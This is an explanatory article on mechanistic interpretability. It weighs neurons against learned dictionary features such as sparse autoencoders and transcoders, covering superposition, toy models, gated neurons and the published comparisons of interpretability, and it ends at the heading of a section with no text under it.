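# Neurons or learned dictionary features: choosing the unit for analysing neural networks

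## Neurons, directions and dictionary features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by identifying the network's parts, what each one does and how they connect. A large language model consists of several billion learned numbers and a procedure for multiplying them. None of the numbers is labelled, so researchers have to choose what to treat as a part, and they usually choose one of two units. A neuron is a small computing element built into the network's architecture. A "feature" from a learned dictionary is a unit of a second, wider network that researchers train on the activity inside the first. Every later claim about the model, from a label for a single part to a diagram of how it does addition, depends on this choice.

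### One token through one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, an attention sublayer adds information from other positions to this vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds an output that depends only on the vector at that position. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) relies on this property for its method.

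Take one token in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its residual stream vector $x$ has 4,096 numbers. In its plainest form, an MLP layer does this with them:

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + m.$$

Each of the 14,336 rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ takes a dot product with $x$, which measures how far $x$ points along that row, and a nonlinearity $\phi$ then acts on each result separately. The textbook choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. This gives the hidden activations $h$. The output projection $W_{\text{out}}$, which many papers call the down projection, squeezes them back to 4,096 numbers, the MLP output $m$, and the layer adds $m$ to the stream. (Llama's actual MLP also has a gate, which needs its own treatment, and a rescaling step in front.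 Neither changes this layout.)

Papers have used "neuron" for a coordinate of $h$, $m$ or $x$. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all three as neuron bases in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and they point out that earlier circuit research had used $m$ when comparing neurons with learned features. Strictly, a neuron is a coordinate of $h$, a single number taken after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. The entries of $m$ and $x$ are coordinates but not neurons. The distinction matters when one tries to rotate the axes.

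### Which axes count

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other axes, so that concepts may line up with them. It usually arises from a nonlinearity that acts on one coordinate at a time. Rotating every vector that the sublayers write into the residual stream, and undoing the rotation in every weight matrix that reads from it, changes the stream's coordinates but not the model's outputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, using a general invertible matrix $M$ instead of a rotation, and concludes that such a space has no privileged basis.

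Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let $h = (1, -1)$ be a pair of hidden values just before a ReLU, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives $Rh = (1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, and rotating that gives $(0.71, 0.71)$:

$$\text{ReLU}(Rh) = (1.41,\ 0) \quad\text{but}\quad R\,\text{ReLU}(h) = (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The two results differ even in length, so no later rotation can make them equal. Rotating an MLP's hidden layer therefore produces a different MLP. In contrast, $m$ goes straight into a sum, so the nonlinearity places no constraint on the direction of its axes.

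Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes, because asking whether a single axis means something only makes sense for axes of this kind. A nonlinearity makes concepts more likely to align with the neuron axes, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do in a trained model.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A concept here is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active on a token therefore learns little about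 the token.

Superposition is one possible cause. A layer is in superposition when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts in a single coordinate. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 when their concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the coordinate can store $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first concept and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in ten thousand. Rare concepts can therefore share a dimension with few errors, and the case for learned dictionaries starts from this result.

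Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, although people often conflate the two. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts that each lie along a different neuron's axis. Rotating the concept directions together by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, but the directions stay at right angles and nothing is in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a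 lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A polysemantic neuron is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the layer contains extra directions to be found.

### Learned dictionaries

If the extra directions do exist, one can try to learn them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a wide network that rebuilds an activation vector $v$ from a few active units. Bricken and colleagues set it up as follows:

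$$f_i(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(v - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat v = b_d + \sum_i f_i(v)\, d_i.$$

Each $i$ is one dictionary feature. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the direction that switches it on, $f_i(v)$ is how active it is, and $d_i$ is the direction it writes into the reconstruction $\hat v$. Training minimises an error term plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v - \hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(v),$$

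where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The directions $d_i$ have length one. Without that constraint, training could dodge the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. In this experiment $v$ was the vector of 512 neuron activations, the training set held 8 billion such vectors, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072. Other researchers train SAEs on the MLP output or the residual stream.

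L0 and reconstruction error measure how well a dictionary performs. L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Reconstruction error, or FVU, is the fraction of the variance in $v$ that the dictionary fails to explain. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. There is a trade-off between low L0 and low FVU, since a reconstruction with more active features can be more accurate.

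Papers tend to use "feature" for both the concept and the dictionary unit. Using one name for both means assuming that training produced units that match the concepts, so it is better to name them separately.

A transcoder has the architecture of an SAE and a different target. It takes in the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

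$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The last term is again the sum of the activations. Unlike an SAE, which describes a state of the model, a transcoder describes a step of its computation. This matters for tracing circuits (small sets of connected units that account for a behaviour). Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames before an MLP seems to activate another SAE feature after it. The path between them runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an effect measured on one sentence may not hold for the next. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed dot product between its writing direction and the later feature's reading direction. A researcher can compute that dot product without running the model.

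Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ for the predicted MLP output there,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

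JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. The training loss is the sum of the squared prediction errors of all the layers, again with a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer transcoders can make circuits shorter, because a concept that the original model reinforces in layer after layer can appear as one feature with many outputs, whereas separate transcoders would need a chain of near-copies. They can also be very large. The biggest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, had 30 million features.

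Swapping all of a model's MLPs for a sparser stand-in produces a replacement model. The natural check is whether it still predicts the same next tokens, and the usual measure is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $P$ and the replacement's $Q$,

$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

with the sum over all possible next tokens $t$. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, insist on the difference between this and FVU, and they are right to. A large error along a direction that later layers ignore ruins the FVU and leaves the predictions alone. A small error along the direction that decides between "is" and "are" does the opposite.

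### An MLP already has the form of a transcoder

Write the plain MLP neuron by neuron, with $r_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, and put it next to a transcoder with reading directions $e_i$ and writing directions $d_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \phi(r_i\cdot x + b_i)\,w_i, \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i)\,d_i.$$

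An MLP layer and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both have a set of reading directions, a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, and a set of writing directions. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) cite this similarity as their reason for scoring neurons on benchmarks others had built for SAEs. They borrow an older description of the MLP as a memory, in which the reading directions supply the keys and the writing directions supply the stored values.

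Neurons and dictionary features differ in number, sparsity and origin. An MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, has 10,240 neurons. One of the public transcoders for that model has about 262,000 features per layer, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. The neurons were trained to predict the next token, with no explicit penalty on how many are active at once, whereas the transcoder features were trained to imitate the layer under a sparsity constraint. One advantage of neurons is that keeping all of them gives exactly zero reconstruction error, because they are the layer.

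### Gated neurons as two units

The parallel needs some repair for recent models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the model families behind much of the recent evidence, all use gated MLPs:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A single neuron now has two reading vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, and one writing vector, $w_{\text{down}}$. With $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, its activation is

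$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, close to zero for very negative $g$ and close to $g$ itself for large positive $g$. (Gemma uses a function of similar shape, GELU.)

A ReLU neuron can only add its writing vector to the stream, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, because $u$ can be positive or negative while the gate is open. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb should come next, and whose other two vectors both point in the direction that represents "review" as the next word. When a verb is due, this neuron strengthens the prediction of "review" if the stream already points towards it and weakens it further if the stream points away from it, so a label that describes one of these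 effects is wrong for the other.

So a gated neuron has two reading vectors and two possible effects, where a transcoder feature has one of each. For strong activations a line of school algebra sorts this out. When $g$ is large and positive, $a \approx gu$, and

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}.$$

Each square depends on a single direction, since $g+u = (w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}})\cdot x$ and $g-u = (w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}})\cdot x$. If $g=4$ and $u=3$, the squares are 49 and 1, so the product $gu$ is 12 (the true activation is 11.8), and nearly all of it comes from the first square. If $u=-3$ instead, the squares are 1 and 49, and the product is −12. A strongly active gated neuron therefore behaves like two ordinary units. One reads along $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}}$ and writes $w_{\text{down}}$, and the other reads along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$ and writes $-w_{\text{down}}$.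 A neuron treated this way is called a sign-split neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two reading directions (up to an overall sign) from the gradient of $a$, and call them effective encoders. They checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the average direction at high activation roughly matched the prediction. The gate was positive for most strong activations, while $u$ was positive and negative about equally often, so it isn't safe to ignore the negative side. They attribute the near-orthogonality of the two effective encoders to $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ being nearly orthogonal. That reason seems slightly off, because the dot product of the sum and difference of these two vectors is $\lVert w_{\text{gate}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert^2$, which is zero when they have equal length, whatever the angle between them.

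The approximation requires $g$ and $u$ to be of similar size. With $g=6$ and $u=1$, the squares are 49 and 25, so neither direction alone accounts for the neuron's output. The approximation also fails for weak activations, because SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative $g$, to about −0.28, which changes the sign of the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons where this dip clearly matters.

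Splitting a neuron's activations by sign can also change whether it seems polysemantic. A neuron that responds to one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$, looks polysemantic as a single unit, but each half may be easy to interpret.

Splitting turns the 10,240 neurons of a Gemma 3 4B layer into 20,480 units, and about half of them are active on any given token, most of them barely. This is far less sparse than a transcoder with an L0 of 47. Top-k selection makes the units sparser by keeping the $k$ largest activations on each token and setting the others to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski use values of $k$ from 32 to 128. They prefer this to one fixed threshold for the whole model because in some models, such as Qwen 3, typical activations grow tenfold from early to late layers. The ranking must use absolute values. The formula in Ye and colleagues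 ranks by signed value, so as written it discards every strongly negative activation.

After this treatment, an MLP is effectively a narrow transcoder with a known L0 and a measurable FVU, so it can be compared fairly with a learned dictionary. However, discarding neurons reduces accuracy. When Ye and colleagues kept only 10 of the 9,216 neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, those 10 explained 16% of the variance (an FVU of 0.84), while an SAE for the same layer explained 70%.

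### What the dispute is about

Neither camp denies that the network computes with neurons, or that many neurons respond to unrelated things over their full range of activity. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, consider neurons too polysemantic to serve as parts of an explanation and build their circuits from learned features. Ameisen and colleagues also see the mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major obstacle for the field. Arora and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons used the wrong vector to represent neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a proper comparison separates positive from negative activations and keeps only the strong ones. The choice of unit also depends on whether a network is in some real sense made of such features or whether researchers impose them afterwards as a convenient description, a question that Bricken and colleagues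 raised in 2023 and deliberately left open. If the network does use the extra units that a dictionary supplies, neurons are too coarse and the dictionary is worth the training compute and the reconstruction error. If it doesn't, a circuit built from those units may be easy to read but fail to describe how the network computes. It is also possible that the network works with neither single neurons nor single learned directions, in which case both camps have the wrong unit.

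## The case for learned dictionary features

The argument for dictionaries starts from the enormous number of people, places, idioms and file formats that language models can complete sentences about. Elhage and colleagues observe that models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. No layer has enough neurons to give each of these concepts its own, but concepts this rare seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with few errors. On this view, a neuron responds to unrelated things because it helps to store many concepts, and each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons. The weights don't label these directions, so researchers have to learn them from the activations.

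### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of sharing, using networks small enough to draw. The input is a list of $n$ invented concepts. Each value $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an importance $I_i$. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

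$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$. The same matrix compresses the concepts and reconstructs them, so concept $i$ at full strength adds $W_j\cdot W_i$ to the readout of every other concept $j$. This overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Any nonzero overlap is interference, because it changes the readout for $j$ even though $j$ itself hasn't changed.

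When a network with two dimensions is trained to represent five concepts, the result depends on sparsity, which is how often each concept is absent. When all the concepts are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

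Take a regular pentagon with directions of length one. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If only concept 1 is present, at full strength, then with no bias

$$W^{\top}Wx = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31) \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\; (1,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31).$$

The ReLU removes the two large errors, which are negative, without weakening the signal. The two small positive errors remain, and the trained networks reduce them with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions. Removing them completely would take directions with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. The output for concept 1 would then be $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$, and the output for each of its neighbours would be $0.31\times1.45 - 0.45 = 0$. However, weak signals would shrink, since a concept present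 at half strength would give an output of 0.28 instead of 0.5.

The main problem arises when two concepts occur together. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, each cancels most of the other and reads 0.19, while concept 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Whether the pentagon is worth using therefore depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the five concepts is present half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any concept contain at least two. That share falls to 20% if each concept is present 10% of the time, and to 2% if each is present 1% of the time.

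### When sharing pays

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version as roughly

$$\mathcal{L} \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more concepts. The second increases with every overlap, positive or negative, and this increase always cancels the gain from adding an extra concept. A linear network therefore represents only the $m$ most important concepts. With the ReLU, and one concept present at full strength, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$, which is zero for opposite directions. This explains why opposite pairs appear first as sparsity rises.

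In the earlier example, two on-off concepts are stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$. Suppose each is present independently with probability $p$. A network that stores only one concept and always reads the other as absent has an expected squared error of $p$. The shared code gets both wrong when both are present, so its error is $2p^2$. Shi and colleagues calculate that sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$, its error is fifty times smaller. This comparison slightly favours sharing, because a network that outputs the average for the concept it dropped has an error of only $p(1-p)$, which lowers the break-even point to one third. The readout has to be nonlinear here too, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are.

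Shi and colleagues also report a more general threshold from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which analyses a quadratic version of the toy model. In that version, sharing can help only if a concept's values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$ exceeds 3 after the mean is subtracted. An on-off concept meets this condition if it is present on fewer than about 21% of tokens, and most nameable properties of text are far rarer than that.

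How a network stores a concept depends on the concept's importance as well as its rarity. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two concepts and one dimension, varying the sparsity and importance of the second concept. The networks either ignored the second concept, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Correlation also affects how concepts are arranged. Concepts that never occur together tend to be stored in opposite directions, while concepts that always occur together tend to be stored at right angles. If real networks behave this way, contexts that exclude each other, such as different languages, are a natural place to look for concepts that share dimensions.

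### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The pentagon does not yet involve neurons, because its two hidden numbers pass through no nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network with a ReLU on the hidden layer. This one had ten concepts and five neurons. When concepts were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. As concepts became rarer, more of the neurons became polysemantic, and below about 4% each concept corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten concepts fitted. (These are the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity level, so an ordinary run can be messier.)

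In a third experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, each absolute value takes two neurons, so the network could handle only 20 inputs without sharing neurons between them. When every input was nonzero, each neuron served a single input. When each input was nonzero only 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still approximated the function. Between these extremes, the most important inputs tended to have dedicated neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one input and small weights for one or more others, so their strongest activations would seem to come from a single input, while their weaker activations would show a mix. Researchers had already seen this pattern in neurons of real language models.

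Elhage and colleagues conjecture from these results that a trained network is a noisy, compressed version of a much larger and sparser network, in which each concept would have its own neuron. A learned dictionary is an attempt to recover those neurons.

The toy networks illustrate this conjecture better than they support it. The experimenters chose the concepts and rewarded the network directly for reconstructing each one, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real models, but suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly an artifact of the setup. Storing values is also easier than computing them. According to a result reviewed by Shi and colleagues, a layer can store $d$ yes-or-no values in a number of dimensions that grows only with $\log d$. The same result limits a fixed-depth network of $m$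 neurons to about $m^2/\log m$ outputs if it must be able to compute any member of a family of yes-or-no functions. For a layer with thousands of neurons, even that limit is far larger than the number of neurons, so it does not rule out the conjecture.

### Evidence from sparse probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in real language models. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven models from the open-weight Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that predict whether a concept is present from only $k$ of a layer's neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ succeeds, one neuron tracks the concept on the test data. If it takes several neurons, the concept may be spread over them.

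Researchers tested neurons in early layers on 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each term, they found single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a larger body of text, however, those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those top examples would have given the neuron a neat but very incomplete label.

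Three such neurons from one early layer respond to "social security", but each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly. Those other things differ between the neurons, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the test text. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere with each other. The weights also fit this account. An idealised circuit for reading phrases out of superposition needs large input weights and large negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

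In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond only to French text, to code in the programming language Go, or to US patent documents. The Go neuron responds to the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages that have the same keyword. Fixing the smallest model's French neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing a French neuron raised this loss by only 0.2%.

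The toy model predicts clean neurons of this kind, so they do not contradict the case for dictionaries. Whether a text is in French affects the prediction of nearly every word in it, so the concept is important enough to have its own neuron. Clean neurons do limit the claim that neurons are unusable, which fits early layers better than middle ones. Gurnee and colleagues are also careful about the word "monosemantic", because a neuron might respond to a second concept so rare that it does not appear in the sampled text.

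Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that concepts share neurons is partly ambiguous, because a probe that needs several neurons may have found a combination of simpler concepts instead of superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each respond to one concept: living people, women or soccer players. A probe would fail with one neuron and succeed with three, as it would under superposition. The "social security" neurons are more convincing evidence because Gurnee and colleagues checked what else each one responds to and found unrelated phrases.

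### The first comparisons of features and neurons

A probe finds only concepts that the researcher thought of in advance. Bricken and colleagues wanted a full list of units, and first tried to build a model that needed no dictionary. They trained networks under strong sparsity pressure, down to a single active neuron at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, for the reason shown in the earlier example of four contexts and one neuron. Bricken and colleagues then turned to sparse autoencoders. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary with 4,096 features, trained on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model.

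One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and it had a single instance. The feature's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, as the toy model would suggest. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. This is a useful check because the autoencoder's training uses no information about what happens after the neurons.

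To test whether typical features were this good, one of the paper's authors rated features and neurons blind, scoring 412 ranges of activation from 162 units. The score reflected how confident and specific an explanation was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented.

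Two automated tests favoured features over neurons. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples, then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. In the second, Claude was given an equal mix of random tokens and tokens that a unit promotes, and used the same explanations to identify the promoted ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

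This is strong evidence about one small model, in a setting that favours dictionaries. The model has only 512 neurons in a single layer to represent all kinds of internet text, so crowding should be severe. The samples covered weak activations as thoroughly as strong ones. This is the right way to test whether a unit has a single meaning, but it puts neurons at a disadvantage because no penalty discourages them from activating on irrelevant tokens. Bricken and colleagues also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. None of this seems enough to explain a gap between scores of 12 and 0.

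Features were also more reproducible than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its random seed and matched each unit in the first model to its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between matched units was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in several languages, and another responds to errors in code. Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation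 made the model identify itself as the bridge.

A feature in the residual stream could be a copy of a neuron from an earlier layer, which would make the dictionary unnecessary. To test this, Templeton and colleagues correlated each of a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so even that neuron accounted for at most 9% of the variance in the feature's activity. They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using a stronger Claude model to explain each unit and predict its activations. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. They also scored higher than neurons from the layer just before the dictionary on specificity, which measures how well the activating text fits the explanation.

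The correlations rule out single neurons as replacements for most features, but not small groups of neurons. None of the three "social security" neurons would correlate well with a feature for that phrase, but together they track it. The test also uses each neuron's whole activation range, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations have different meanings would match poorly. Later benchmark comparisons test neurons more fairly.

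### What changed in practice

These results changed interpretability researchers' daily work, most visibly in the number of units they deal with. Almost 12 million features in the largest Sonnet dictionary, all from a single layer, were active at least once in a test on 10 million tokens, even though the other 65% never were. Dictionaries this large are expensive. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 times as many features as neurons, trained on an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it could cost more than training the original model.

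Dictionary learning also provides units in places that have no neurons, such as the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than an MLP's hidden layer and partly because it collects concepts that several layers build jointly. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so that every type of sublayer had the same kind of unit.

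Nobody can read millions of units by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Checking those labels thoroughly is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, predicting the activations of 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Researchers check samples instead, so no person has closely examined most of the labels in a large dictionary.

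Circuit diagrams also began to use features as nodes, in place of neurons and attention heads. An early example is a Sonnet feature that responds to functions that add numbers, whatever they are named. It was among the ten features with the largest estimated effect when the model worked out the result of code that called such a function. Forcing the feature on made the model treat a multiplication as an addition. Marks and colleagues, and later Ameisen and colleagues, built methods that map whole circuits of features.

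### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The argument infers superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, from neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. This inference is weaker than it looks because such polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) presents superposition as a possible cause of only some of them. The reverse inference is sound, as Gurnee and colleagues note, because if a layer's neurons have to respond to many more concepts than there are neurons, some of them must respond to more than one.

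Rotated concept directions and the neuron with four contexts, both described earlier, are two of these other ways. Shi and colleagues review a third, in which the layer has enough neurons for every concept. Random starting weights can lead several concepts to the same neuron, and noise or a sparsity penalty during training can keep them there. The computation itself may also require neurons that respond to more than one quantity. A ReLU layer can multiply two quantities $x$ and $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$, as in the identity for gated neurons. Some of its neurons then respond whenever either quantity is large, even though the layer represents only two quantities and has more than enough neurons for both.

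Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a confound in the usual measures: the inputs that seem to trigger several concepts may share a word. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" in every sense then appears to represent both rivers and finance. Other neurons may represent a single concept that people have no name for. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to passive verbs, the prepositions next to them and certain past participles. These could be separate concepts, or they could form one grammatical category that is useful to the model but has no standard name.

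The cause matters because it determines whether a dictionary helps. If concept directions are only rotated relative to the neurons, a dictionary with no more units than the layer has neurons can separate them. If a layer's activations are identical in two contexts, no dictionary of any size can tell those contexts apart. And if the network needs $x+y$, separate features for $x$ and $y$ would describe the input well but hide the addition that the network performs.

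The case for dictionary features is good, although it rests on several pieces of evidence and no single proof. Word senses and unnamed concepts can't plausibly explain why one neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. Rotation can't explain thousands of interpretable features in a layer of 512 neurons, at least if those features stand for different concepts, but larger dictionaries tend to split one concept into several features. The features also reflect more than the training text. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the resulting model, they found many features for single tokens and could make little sense of the rest.

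They also found that the Arabic features of their two models were active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the features' effects on the output was only 0.23. Both features raised the probability of Arabic characters, but their small effects on other tokens differed, apparently at random. Superposition specifically predicts this pattern, because if concepts have overlapping directions, each should slightly affect unrelated predictions, and these effects should differ between training runs.

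Together with the "social security" neurons, this makes superposition a likely cause of much of the mixing. Nobody seems to have measured how much each possible cause contributes to the mixing in any trained language model.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Suppose each neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B represented a single, different concept. The layer would still write 14,336 directions into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so they could not all be orthogonal. A researcher could interpret the layer neuron by neuron but would still need another method to decompose the residual stream.

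## The case for reading neurons directly

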